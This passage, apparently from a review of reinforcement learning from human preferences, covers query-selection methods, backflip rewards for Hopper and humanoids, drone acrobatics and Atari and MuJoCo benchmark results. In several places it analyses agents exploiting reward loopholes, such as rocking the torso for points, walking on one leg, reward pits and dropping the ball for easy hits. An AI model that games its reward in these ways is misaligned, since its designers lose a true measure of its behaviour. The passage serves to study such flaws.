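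Their selection rule looks at movement instead. For each clip, the program estimates how densely the positions of the robot's hand cluster together. An arm that stays in one place has a high density. From a random set of pairs, the program keeps the 30% with the most movement. It then finds the line along which each hand moved most, represents it by an arrow of length 1, and multiplies the two arrows together:

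d = v₀ · v₁

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The program shows people the pairs with the lowest values. (A line can be followed in either direction, and the formula doesn't specify which end of it the arrow should point to.)

The method also gives the agent an extra reward for exploring positions that are common in the clips already compared but rare in its own recent experience. This reward shrinks as training goes on.

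Ni and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a window or locking a door. They used 250 labels for four of the tasks and 1,000 for the other two. After a million steps, agents trained with *PEBBLE* succeeded in 53% of attempts on average. Adding the new selection rule and the exploration reward raised this to 86%. Adding them to another method, Meta-Reward-Net, raised its average from 54% to 97%. On the door-locking task, the stronger version succeeded in close to 100% of attempts with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

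Every label came from a program that consulted the true reward, so no pair was difficult to label. The results are good evidence that the chosen clips and the added exploration help the agent learn, but they can't show that people find the pairs easier to judge. A further test suggests that easier pairs would matter in practice. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, the success rate of their selection rule fell on both tasks they tried.

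The policies also worked on a real robot arm. Ni and colleagues had trained them in simulation and picked the best of several runs for each method. In 20 attempts at opening a door, their agent succeeded 85% of the time and *PEBBLE*'s succeeded 50% of the time.

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) measured which pairs of videos people could tell apart. They showed five people a reference video of a four-legged robot walking and two other videos, and asked which of the two was closer to the reference in body height and tilt. Each person answered 105 questions, taking about seven seconds on each. When the two videos were almost equally close to the reference, people said they couldn't decide about 60% of the time. Everyone could always decide when the difference was above 0.4 on the researchers' scale. When people chose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even for the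 hardest pairs.

An agent that improves in small steps produces many such undecidable pairs, because its behaviour today closely resembles its behaviour yesterday. Kadokawa and colleagues therefore train a completely new policy after every update of the reward model, then compare its behaviour with that of earlier policies. A second network, the discriminator, learns from the "can't decide" answers to predict whether a person could tell two policies apart. The new policy trains on a mixture of two rewards:

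reward = 0.4 × learned preference reward + 0.6 × predicted ease of telling it apart from earlier policies

The program is also meant to favour easily distinguished pairs when it chooses which earlier policy to show, but with the published setting this has almost no effect. Each pair is weighted by exp(0.001 × D), where D is the discriminator's probability that people can tell the pair apart, so a pair with D = 1 is only 0.1% more likely to appear than one with D = 0. Nearly all of the discriminator's benefit must therefore come from the mixed reward.

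For the training experiments, a program replaced the five people. It answered "can't decide" whenever the difference between two policies was below a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 based on the human answers. They report that *DAPPER* needed about a tenth as many comparisons as earlier approaches. At the highest threshold, the approach of Christiano and colleagues did not reach the target within 2,000 comparisons, and a version of *DAPPER* without the second reward needed over three times as many as the full method.

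Part of this gain comes from restarting the agent from random weights rather than from easier questions. When Kadokawa and colleagues set the threshold to zero, so that the program could answer every question, their method still did better than the 2017 approach. Restarting lets the agent find very different ways of walking, while a policy that changes gradually tends to produce behaviour similar to what it produced before.

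Retraining uses a lot of computing, so each round takes 13 to 14 minutes. A person would need about 70 seconds of that to answer ten questions. The new method still reached the target in about half the total time of the fastest version of the older approach, because it needed so few rounds. However, it needed hundreds of comparisons to learn a simple posture, and it relied on measurements chosen by hand, such as body height and tilt, and on written limits for speed, turning and collisions.

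### Asking questions in batches

All these methods need people to be available repeatedly during training. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes a method that saves up questions and asks them in a few large batches, so several people can answer at the same time.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known measurements, and people's answers serve to estimate the weights. For each pair of trajectories, let x be the list of differences between their total measurements. The information gathered so far is summarised in a matrix

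V = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + …

where λ is a small starting value and I is the identity matrix. The weights that remain plausible form an ellipsoid, and its volume shrinks as the determinant of V grows. Statisticians call a set of questions D-optimal if it makes this determinant as large as possible.

Suppose there are only two measurements, speed and height, and λ is 1. After nine questions about pairs that differ only by one unit of speed, V has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 10. A tenth such question would raise the determinant to 11, but a question about a pair that differs only by one unit of height would raise it to 20, so the program asks about height. This rule needs no ensemble, and it depends only on which questions people have been asked, not on their answers.

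In each round, the program draws a random set of weights from those still plausible, trains a policy for the reward they define, and stores a pair of trajectories without asking anyone about it. Drawing the weights at random makes the agent explore behaviour that might be good. Once the stored pairs could increase the determinant by a set factor (a doubling, in the experiments), the program selects the most informative pairs, one at a time, until the selected pairs provide as much information as all the stored pairs would. The number of batches grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

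Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a limit on the method's total regret, which is the amount by which the policies it tries fall short of the best possible policy, added up over T rounds. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is at most proportional to

√(κd³T)

The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many rounds cut it in half. The constant κ accounts for the fact that an answer gives less information when one trajectory is much better than the other. It is 4 if all trajectories score the same, and about 150 if scores can differ by 5. A version without batches, designed purely for exploration, has a similar guarantee for the single policy it returns at the end. The number of rounds needed to bring that policy within ε of the best is proportional to κd³/ε², so doubling the number of measurements, d, multiplies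 the rounds by eight.

The proofs assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and that the learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward it is given, which is not guaranteed for neural networks. They also don't show that batches reduce the number of questions. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, in the worst case, any method with regret that grows like √T needs a number of questions proportional to T.

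The evidence for savings comes from one experiment, in which an agent learned to balance a pole on a cart from synthetic labels. All the versions performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, and the version with selected batches needed the fewest comparisons. None used more than 150 comparisons, while ordinary reinforcement learning read the true reward 4,915,200 times. However, reading the reward takes almost no effort in a simulator, and each comparison covered runs of 150 steps, which would take a person longer to judge than the one- or two-second clips used in 2017.

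## Why do backflips and other acrobatic movements suit this method?

Almost anyone can see whether a backflip went well, but it is much harder to express that judgement as a formula. Christiano and colleagues taught agents three behaviours for which the benchmarks had no reward, including a backflip by Hopper, the one-legged robot. Benchmark tasks do have a true reward, which researchers can use to check how well an agent trained on comparisons performs.

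### The backflip experiment

The researchers did the labelling themselves, making 900 comparisons in less than an hour, or less than four seconds each on average. According to OpenAI, they chose which of two clips came closer to a backflip. The 1,800 clips lasted 1.5 seconds each, or 45 minutes in total. The agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, so the researchers saw roughly 1% of its practice.

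If the backflip training used the same settings as the standard robot tasks, about 225 of the comparisons would have shown an untrained robot moving at random. By the end of training, Hopper did one backflip after another and landed upright each time. The evidence for this is a video, because there was no true reward to measure the backflips with.

Lee and colleagues later taught Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons of one-second clips, using *PEBBLE*, which explores early in training and reuses past experience. The 2017 work used 18 times as many comparisons, but the two papers did not measure the quality of the flips in the same way.

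### The hand-written alternative

Researchers at OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. Their formula was

reward = backroll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × vel_act + 0.05 × backslide)

*Backroll* is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, in radians per second (a full turn is 6.28 radians). It multiplies the rest of the formula, so a robot that isn't rotating scores zero, and one that rotates forwards normally loses points.

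*Height* is the height of the torso in metres. Hopper starts each run at 1.25 metres, which adds 0.375 to the bracket.

*Vel_act* measures how hard the motors are working. For each of the three hinges, the program multiplies the turning force by the hinge's turning speed, then adds the results. The sum is positive when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving, as when a leg straightens in a jump, and negative when the motors act as brakes.

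*Backslide* is the robot's backward speed in metres per second. The researchers presumably included it because a robot doing a backflip also tends to travel backwards.

The formula has no term for leaving the ground, completing a turn or landing on the foot. The table illustrates the effect with invented numbers. In all three cases, the torso rotates backwards at 10 radians per second and the robot doesn't slide.

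| Movement (illustration only) | Height | Vel_act | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip in the air | 1.5 m | 0 | 14.5 |
| Tumble near the ground | 0.4 m | 0 | 11.2 |
| Tumble near the ground, motors working | 0.4 m | 4 | 15.2 |

The tumble earns 77% as much reward as the flip, and a little work by the motors (a vel_act of 4) is enough to put it ahead. The limits on the forces and the recorded hinge speeds allow vel_act values up to 30.

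The formula nevertheless produced backflips, probably because a robot can't keep rotating at 10 radians per second while lying on the ground. The agent has to jump to keep collecting reward. The formula therefore relies on the simulator's physics to rule out bad behaviour that it doesn't penalise.

The researchers described the result as successful but "a lot less elegant" than the backflip learned from comparisons, though they were judging two short animations of robots they had trained themselves. The formula also weakens Christiano and colleagues' claim in the 2017 paper that it was unclear how to design a reward for these behaviours by hand, since two hours were enough for the backflip. Comparisons took half the time and, in the researchers' view, gave a better-looking flip.

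*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) also uses the Hopper backflip as a test task, but its labels are synthetic, computed from a reward that somebody first had to write.

### High scores and few flips

In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), Gandhi, Oates and colleagues used OpenAI's formula to test three ways of teaching Hopper to backflip. One agent trained directly on the formula. Another learned from 350 comparisons intended to produce as many backflips as possible in eight seconds.

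The remaining agent learned to imitate a video. A person saw 0.3 seconds of the video next to the corresponding 0.3 seconds of the agent's behaviour, and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A neural network learned to predict these ratings, and its predictions served as the reward. This agent also had 350 judgements. In both cases, 200 were about random movement and 150 came during training.

Gandhi and colleagues then scored all three agents with the formula and counted their flips by hand.

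| What the agent learned from | Score on the formula | Flips in 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The hand-written formula | 19,860 | 2 |
| 350 comparisons | 2,064 | 1 |
| 350 ratings of similarity to a video | 3,365 | 2 |

The agent trained on the formula scored almost six times as much as the one that imitated the video, but did the same number of flips. A rough calculation shows that most of its points can't have come from flipping. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so a full backward turn adds 6.28 / 0.008, or 785, to the total backroll, however fast the robot turns. At standing height the bracket is 1.375, so two flips are worth about 2,160 points. Even with the torso two metres up and every other term at its maximum, the bracket is only 5.1, and two flips are worth about 8,000.

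An agent could collect the rest by rocking its torso, for example backwards at 10 radians per second with a vel_act of 10, then forwards at the same speed with a vel_act of −10. At standing height, the backward step gains 23.75 points and the forward step loses only 3.75, so the robot gains 20 points in two steps and ends up where it started. If it could keep this up for eight seconds, it would collect 10,000 points without flipping. This is only a calculation, and the agent may have gained its points another way. For example, if the program put the policy's raw outputs into the formula before limiting them to the range from −1 to 1, vel_act could have been larger than 30.

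The formula's score is a poor measure of backflipping. It would rank the formula-trained agent far above the others, while a person counting flips would rate that agent equal to the one that imitated the video. An agent trained on a formula will usually score well on that formula, so the score is weak evidence of which method taught the better backflip.

The flip counts are weak evidence too, because the methods differ by a single flip and there is only one result for each, with no indication of how much it would vary if the training were repeated. The agent that learned from comparisons had fewer than half as many comparisons as Hopper had in 2017. The agent that imitated the video benefited indirectly from the formula, because the video showed the best run of the agent trained on the formula.

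In a further test that avoided this problem, Gandhi and colleagues replaced the video with a six-second YouTube clip of a person doing a backflip. With 365 ratings, Hopper, a robot with one leg and no arms, learned to do a backflip. The rater had to match the robot's positions to those of a human body. The researchers relied on people being able to do this, which is hard for a computer.

### What makes a task suitable

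A backflip is short enough to judge from a single clip. At 10 radians per second, a full turn takes 0.63 seconds, so the take-off, turn and landing all fit into 1.5 seconds. The person judging doesn't need to know what happened before or after the clip. Finding the way out of a building would be harder to teach with clips of this length, because a wrong turn can look just like a right one.

Progress towards a backflip is also visible long before the robot can do one. Nothing in the early clips resembles a flip, so if people could only say whether they had seen one, they would say "no" hundreds of times and the agent would learn nothing. However, they can still prefer a robot that topples backwards to one that topples forwards, and later a robot that gets halfway round to one that barely leaves the ground. Gandhi and colleagues ran into this difficulty with their ratings. Most clips of random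 movement got a 1, the lowest rating, which left the network too few examples of higher ratings to learn from, so they had to change how they sampled the training data.

People can also recognise a promising start that a simple measurement would miss. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model writes the reward functions and a person picks the best results. A volunteer used this method to teach a simulated humanoid to jump, choosing clumsy attempts that had the right kind of movement. A robot that just lifted its legs would probably have scored better on the task's basic measure of success.

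Practice also has to be quick and harmless to the robot. The simulator ran Hopper's practice much faster than real time, and falls did no damage. A physical robot would need repairs and someone to pick it up when it fell.

Even when these conditions are met, a simple formula that captures the goal, or a person who can demonstrate the behaviour, may be easier to use than comparisons. For Hopper's backflip, the formula left out most of what people look for, and nobody has a body like Hopper's with which to demonstrate the movement.

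A reward that scores each moment separately cannot teach every movement, even in a simulator. For a double backflip, the reward has to depend on how many turns the robot has already made. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), a reward model without that information failed to teach the double backflip.

### A one-legged run and a steady drive

Christiano and colleagues taught two other new behaviours that help test these conditions. In one, the simulated runner half-cheetah learned to move forward on one of its two legs. This took 800 comparisons and less than an hour. A short clip shows clearly whether the other leg is touching the ground, and half-cheetah can practise as easily as Hopper.

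It's less clear that running on one leg needs human judgement, because a programmer could reward the robot's forward speed and subtract a penalty whenever the wrong foot touches the ground. The 2017 paper doesn't compare its result with such a reward, so it shows that human comparisons can teach a one-legged run, but not that they are the best way to teach it.

In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, on the benchmark's hand-written reward for walking. It learned to walk on one leg and still got the maximum score, because the formula didn't specify how many legs to use. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

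Comparisons can also teach differences in style. In *LEMUR* (2026), two of the researchers each made 200 comparisons of a simulated cheetah in less than half an hour. One preferred fast running, and the other preferred calm, low-effort movement. An agent trained on the first person's answers took long, bounding strides, while an agent trained on the second person's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. Both people knew the task and the method well, so the experiment doesn't show how well a newcomer would do.

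The third behaviour in the 2017 paper was keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro, where players normally score by overtaking. Labellers had instructions to prefer clips in which the agent neither passed other cars nor let them pass. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, the agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for much of the game, although changes in the background confused it.

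Unlike the backflip, the Enduro behaviour can be demonstrated by a person with an ordinary game controller. Comparisons still worked, so the method can suit tasks that people are able to demonstrate. The two cars' relative movement is easy to see in a clip, and so are small improvements, since an agent that drifts slowly past another car is doing better than one that races past. A reward formula would be simple to write for a program with access to every car's position, but the agent and the reward model receive only the screen image.

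The written instructions said that having no other cars nearby was also acceptable, so an agent could have satisfied them by finding an empty stretch of road and staying there. The agent's actual behaviour suggests that this loophole wasn't a serious problem.

As with the backflip, the researchers gave all the feedback for these two behaviours themselves. They knew what the algorithm needed and could adapt their judgements to the agent's progress, so the results don't show that people without that knowledge could teach new behaviours as quickly.

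### Acrobatic flight

For several years, most of the evidence came from simulated robots. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a real four-rotor drone. They taught it to fly the powerloop, which is a repeated vertical circle, and a vertical figure of eight made of two such loops.

Acrobatic flight meets most of the same conditions. The clips lasted 1.25 seconds, and the drone flew in a simulator, where crashes did no damage. However, partial progress leads less reliably to a full flip, because many agents did half a flip and then got stuck. Skilled pilots can demonstrate some manoeuvres, but judging a manoeuvre takes much less skill than flying it.

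As in *PEBBLE*, the drone first explores by itself. The program then uses five reward networks, whose average output is the reward for each step and whose spread shows how uncertain that reward is. Adding these up over a clip gives an average score μ and a spread σ. In place of the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard bell curve is below x. Suppose clip 1 has a lead of 0.8. If both clips have a spread of 0.4, the predicted probability is 0.92. If both have a spread of 2, it falls to 0.61, because the networks may be wrong about which clip is better.

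If the five networks became identical, every spread would be zero and the formula would treat every prediction as certain. The program therefore adds a penalty that keeps the average spread per step close to 0.05. To encourage the agent to explore, it also adds a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree. Before each round of retraining, the program resets the network that was worst at predicting the latest answers.

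To measure the results, Merk and colleagues wrote a reward for the powerloop by hand. For each step, it is roughly

0.5 × speed along the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − a small penalty for jerky commands

Drifting one metre out of the plane therefore lowers the reward by as much as flying at 6 metres per second along the circle raises it. An agent trained directly on this reward scored 432 on average. With 1,000 synthetic labels based on the same reward, the new method scored 382, or 88.4% of that score. An earlier method that uses the Bradley–Terry formula scored 239, or 55.2%.

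Each average comes from only three training runs, and the runs varied widely. Direct training averaged 432 with a standard deviation of 191, and the new method averaged 382 with a standard deviation of 81, so the difference may be due to chance. The tests of individual parts are also hard to interpret. The new probability formula raised the earlier method's average to 281, but adding the exploration bonus lowered it to 154. It reached 382 only when the program also reset the worst network. Merk and colleagues credit the probability formula and the bonus with the largest individual gains, which fits their results for a simulated walking robot but not those for the drone.

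In a further experiment, a person provided the answers, giving 1,000 usable ones from 1,064 pairs. The whole process took 4 hours and 43 minutes, including training. Excluding ties, the person's answers agreed with the hand-written reward on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The person giving the answers had also designed the reward formula. Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses qualities such as smoothness and timing, which people notice when they watch a whole manoeuvre. This is plausible, but some of the disagreement between the answers and the formula may come from the person rather than the formula. The program chose many of the pairs because the networks' predictions differed, so close decisions were probably more common than in a random sample. The paper also doesn't measure how often a second person, or the same person on another day,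 would have given the same answers.

However, if the formula is a poor guide to good flying, the 88.4% is less impressive than it looks, because it measures how well the method can recover that formula from comparisons rather than how good the resulting flight looks to a person.

The real flights are more direct evidence. Merk and colleagues transferred the policies to a 220-gram drone without further training, and it flew continuous powerloops with all four, whether they came from the hand-written reward, synthetic labels or human answers. The earlier method also succeeded, so these flights don't show that the new one is better. The drone also flew a figure of eight, which had no hand-written reward and was learned from human comparisons with the same settings. They present photographs and video of these flights, but no success rate over many attempts.

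The person judging the clips could see the drone's path but not how much energy it used or how abruptly it changed its rotor speeds. The camera angle also affected what they could see.

### Writing a reward for each phase

OpenAI's backflip formula has the same terms throughout the movement, so it rewards rotation on the ground almost as much as rotation in the air. A programmer can avoid this by dividing the movement into phases. Cao, Zhang and colleagues did this for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot in *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots* (2025).

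A program determines which phase the robot is in, mainly from the robot's height and whether its feet are touching the ground. Each phase has its own main reward.

| Phase | Main reward per step |
|---|---|
| Stand | 2 |
| Crouch | 2 × downward speed, with the feet on the ground |
| Jump | 2 × upward speed + 0.5 × backward rotation speed |
| Air | 2 × backward rotation speed |
| Land | 20 × exp(−10 × speed) |

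A robot tumbling on the ground gets no reward for rotating unless the program classifies it as jumping or in the air. Landing has the largest weight, and the robot gets most of the landing reward only if it almost stops. That reward is 20 when the robot is still, 7.4 at 0.1 metres per second and 0.13 at 0.5 metres per second.

Eight more terms cover matters such as balance, sudden movements and joint limits. One penalises the robot when its joints depart from a target pose for the current phase, so the designers also had to decide on the joint angles of a good crouch. Nobody needed to know such angles to label the comparisons for Hopper.

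Even with this reward, the robot had trouble discovering the movement, so Cao and colleagues added a second agent that pushes or lifts the robot's pelvis in the simulator, like a gymnastics coach. At first, during the jump and flight, this agent can push upwards with up to 100 newtons, a little under a third of the robot's weight. The limit shrinks as the robot improves, until the robot has to flip without help. The robot succeeded in more than 90% of simulated attempts.

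The researchers also tuned the reward by hand for a version without the coach, because the task was sensitive to the details of the reward. The drawback of this approach is that each new movement needs its own phases, weights and target poses, and an engineer who understands the movement well enough to choose them. Cao and colleagues didn't try the backflip on the real robot because they lacked the money and space, but they got similar results in a second simulator.

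### Copying recorded human movement

A humanoid robot has another option that Hopper lacks, since it can copy a person. The designer starts with a recording of human movement and adapts it to the robot's proportions. At each moment, the program compares the robot with the recording. *UniLab* (2026) describes a typical reward for each measurement, such as the position or the speed of a body part:

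reward = exp(−e² / σ²)

Here e is the robot's error and σ sets how much error is acceptable. A perfect match gives a reward of 1, an error of σ gives 0.37, and an error of 2σ gives 0.02. The program adds up such terms for different measurements and subtracts penalties for unwanted behaviour.

This reward is still hand-written, but the recording describes the movement, so the formula doesn't have to. *UniLab* uses much the same reward, with some weights and limits adjusted, to teach the G1 to climb and to do a 360-degree flip. For a new movement, the designer mainly needs a new recording. The robot also doesn't have to discover the flip by luck, because the recording shows where its body should be at every moment.

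Cao and colleagues used this approach for dancing in 2025, with eight recorded dances that the robot's manufacturer had adapted to the G1. Unlike their backflip, the dancing worked on the real robot. In *OmniXtreme* (2026), a single policy performed flips, other acrobatics and breakdancing on a real G1. Its training combined what policies for separate movements had learned, then used reinforcement learning to adapt the combined policy to the limits of the robot's motors.

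Motion imitation still has unsolved problems. According to *Extreme-RGMT* (2026), fast movements can get too little attention when a policy learns them together with many ordinary ones, but then practising only the difficult movements can make the ordinary ones worse. A recording of a successful flip also doesn't show how to recover from a failed one. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) combines learning highly dynamic movements from video with training to recover from falls.

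*MAPL* (2026) describes teaching legged robots through preferences as relatively unexplored and attributes this to the number of goals a walking robot has to meet at once. The robot has to keep its balance, move at the right speed and avoid wasting energy, and a single judgement about which clip is better doesn't show which of these goals mattered.

### Choosing an approach

In 2026, imitation is a better way to teach a humanoid robot a backflip than learning from human preferences. Recordings of people doing backflips exist, the robot's body is similar enough to a person's to copy them, and imitation has worked on real robots. Collecting hundreds of comparisons would be slow, and a recording already shows the movement in detail.

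A hand-written reward makes more sense when engineers can measure what they want and have no suitable recording. It is also better for requirements that people can't see in a video, such as low forces in the joints. Dividing the movement into phases gives engineers precise control over each part, and if the landing is poor, they know which terms to change. With a reward learned from comparisons, they would have to collect more comparisons of landings and hope that the reward network improved as intended.

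Comparisons are most useful when the body has no human counterpart, as with Hopper or a drone, or when the remaining difference between good and bad behaviour is one of style. A designer who wants a different manoeuvre can leave the program unchanged and give different answers, as Merk and colleagues did for the figure of eight. This takes several hours of someone's attention, and the behaviour can only be as good as that person's ability to judge it.

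The approaches can also be combined. A recording or a simple formula could teach the robot the basic movement. People would then compare complete flips and judge only their quality, instead of using a quarter of their answers on a robot that can't yet jump.

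## How well do agents perform without the true reward?

On benchmark tasks, researchers can hide the true reward during training, then use it to score the result. For each task, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents from people's comparisons, some from synthetic labels, and some directly from the true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The synthetic labels help explain a low score. They always agree with the true reward, so if an agent trained on them does badly, either the comparisons carry too little information or the program failed to learn from them. If that agent does well but the one trained on human labels does badly, the problem is with the human labels. The labellers may have made mistakes, or they may have wanted something other than what the true reward measures.

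### Instructions for the labellers

Most of the human labels came from contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. They could not have guessed that a robot should travel right rather than left, so the researchers gave them a short guide to each task.

| Robot task | Which clip to prefer |
|---|---|
| Hopper, Walker | The one whose centre moves further right; if roughly tied, the one whose centre is higher |
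| Swimmer, Cheetah | The one that moves right faster |
| Ant | The one that stands upright, or failing that has a higher centre; if both or neither stand, the one that moves right faster |
| Reacher | The one that keeps the dot on its arm closer to a target dot |
| Pendulum | The one whose pendulum points roughly up |
| Double pendulum | The one with both pendulums up and the cart near the centre of the track |

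Some of the guides for contractors come close to stating a reward function in words, including details that a programmer would otherwise put into the formula. For Reacher, the instructions add that being near the target for a while and far from it for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. If one arm spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, while another stays at distance 1, a reward equal to minus the distance would score the arms equally, because both average −1. Minus the squared distance gives averages of −2 and −1, so the second arm scores higher, as the instructions require.

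The guides for the games listed good and bad events. In BeamRider, for example, shooting an enemy ship was good and getting shot was very bad. The benchmarks therefore test whether contractors can apply a goal that an expert has already written down, which is easier than conveying a goal of their own.

### Eight robots and seven games

With 700 labels, agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight robot tasks, though their training was less stable and their results varied more. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents that had the true reward. Human labels were usually a little less effective than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, a human label was between half as useful as a synthetic label and equally useful.

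The Atari games were harder. Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 human labels per game and compared the results with training on varying numbers of synthetic labels. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match ordinary training or come close. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent trained on synthetic labels eventually came near the level of ordinary training but learned more slowly.

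In Space Invaders, the agent never matched ordinary training, although it often got past the first level. It also fell short in Breakout, a game about breaking blocks with a ball, where it scored about 20, or 50 with enough labels. Leike and colleagues were harsher in their DeepMind post, naming Breakout as a game where the system failed to work at all.

In Q\*bert, the other game Christiano and colleagues name, the agent trained with synthetic labels came close to matching ordinary training after a slow start, but with human labels it never learned to beat the first level. They suggest that short clips of Q\*bert are confusing and hard to judge. The human answers seem to be the problem here too, since the same method worked when a program gave the answers.

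In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels learned to overtake other cars and outscored the agent trained on the true reward, while the agent trained on synthetic labels learned little. In most of the other games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

### Beating the true reward

An agent that drives at random in Enduro rarely overtakes anyone, so the learning algorithm has few successes to build on. Synthetic labels have the same problem because they follow the game score. A person comparing two clips can see that only one car is catching up with the traffic, and will tend to prefer that clip. The reward model then rewards catching up, so the agent can improve long before it first overtakes another car. Rewarding partial progress in this way is called *reward shaping*.

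How much people's shaping of the reward helps depends on the learning algorithm. In Enduro, it made up for poor exploration by the actor-critic algorithm that Christiano and colleagues used. They note that their agent did about as well with human labels as DQN, an older algorithm, had done with the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues later combined synthetic labels with a version of DQN, which didn't have the same weakness, and their agent scored 1,600 in Enduro, against 0 for Christiano and colleagues' 2017 algorithm.

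Ant, a four-legged robot, also did much better with human labels than with synthetic ones, probably because of the instructions given to the contractors who labelled the clips. They had to put standing upright first and could consider speed only when both robots were standing or neither was. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it added the bonus to the other terms, so enough speed could make up for poor posture. The researchers came up with the rule of putting posture first, and the contractors applied it. A program could have applied the same rule, and the resulting synthetic labels would have shown whether the rule alone explains the gain. Christiano and colleagues don't report such a test.

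Shaping may also explain why agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did better on the robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward, even though no person provided the labels. The learned reward's imprecise timing can help because it also rewards the agent for the steps that lead to success.

Each 2017 result from human labels comes from one training run, while the other results are averages of five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. A lucky or unlucky run could therefore explain some of the differences, including the one on Ant. One of the researchers labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, so contractors labelled only six of the eight robot tasks. Progress on Hopper was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the labelling schedule.

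### What demonstrations added in 2018

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the test on nine games with up to 6,800 labels. They dropped Space Invaders from the earlier seven games because they had no demonstrations for it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore a long way to find points. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine rounds of each game as demonstrations. The agent first learned to imitate these demonstrations, then trained on the learned reward while still learning from the demonstrations.

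The recordings took much less human time than the labels. The five recordings of Montezuma's Revenge contain 20 minutes of play, while 6,800 labels take about nine hours at the paper's rate of 750 an hour.

The table compares this method with the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Both agents had the demonstrations. The comparisons used to learn the reward were synthetic, and the program added as many as 1,000 more on the assumption that a clip from a demonstration is better than a clip of the agent's early play.

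| Game | Demonstrator's average | Agent with true reward | Agent with learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 5,170 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 310 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,930 | 1,200 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Pong | −8 | 11 | 19 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 21,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 |

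Agents trained on the learned reward outscored those trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye. In Beamrider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, they reached 62% to 79% of the true-reward score. They reached about a third in Hero, a little over a quarter in Breakout and 4% in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the two kinds of agent received unequal amounts of feedback. The 6,800 preference comparisons covered at most 340,000 of an agent's 50 million steps, while agents trained on the true reward received it at every step.

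Demonstrations helped most in the three added games and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels outperformed one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the recordings, often a single round, made a large difference. But in Enduro, where the expert played poorly, agents that had to imitate the demonstrations scored lower than agents without them. In Breakout, the automatic labels hurt performance because they favoured an expert who had never used the best tactic, which is to send the ball through a gap so that it bounces behind the wall.

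### Why comparisons alone failed

Without demonstrations, agents trained from comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model learns only from clips of what the agent has done, and an untrained agent in these games almost never earns a point, so most comparisons are ties between two uneventful clips. The reward model learns little from these ties and gives the agent no incentive to explore, so the next clips look much like the last ones. A demonstration helps by taking the agent to places where it can earn points.

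Ibarz and colleagues tested labels from contractors on all nine games, always with demonstrations. The contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, as people had in Enduro. This might have been expected to help the agent, but it led to what the paper calls "reward pits", in which the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless behaviour.

This can happen if, for example, labellers like to see the agent walk towards a ladder, and the reward model learns to give 1 for each step towards it and 0 for each step away. An agent that walks 20 steps to the ladder scores 20 points, while one that steps forwards and back for 1,000 steps scores 500 without reaching it. The potential shaping described earlier prevents this because, apart from discounting, each step back loses as many points as the step forward gained. For the learned reward to do the same,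 labellers would have to dislike steps away exactly as much as they like steps towards the ladder, and nobody had told them to judge that way.

Human labels did clearly worse than synthetic ones in three games. In Pong and Breakout, labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Mistaken answers also did more damage there than in most games. Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, probably because of helpful shaping. As in 2017, each human result came from a single run.

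### Are comparisons harder to learn from in principle?

Montezuma's Revenge is also very hard for ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations, so the failure there may be due more to the difficulty of exploration than to learning from comparisons. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) compared reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with learning from rewards. They proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that learns from comparisons needs no additional practice in the environment, only a limited number of human answers.

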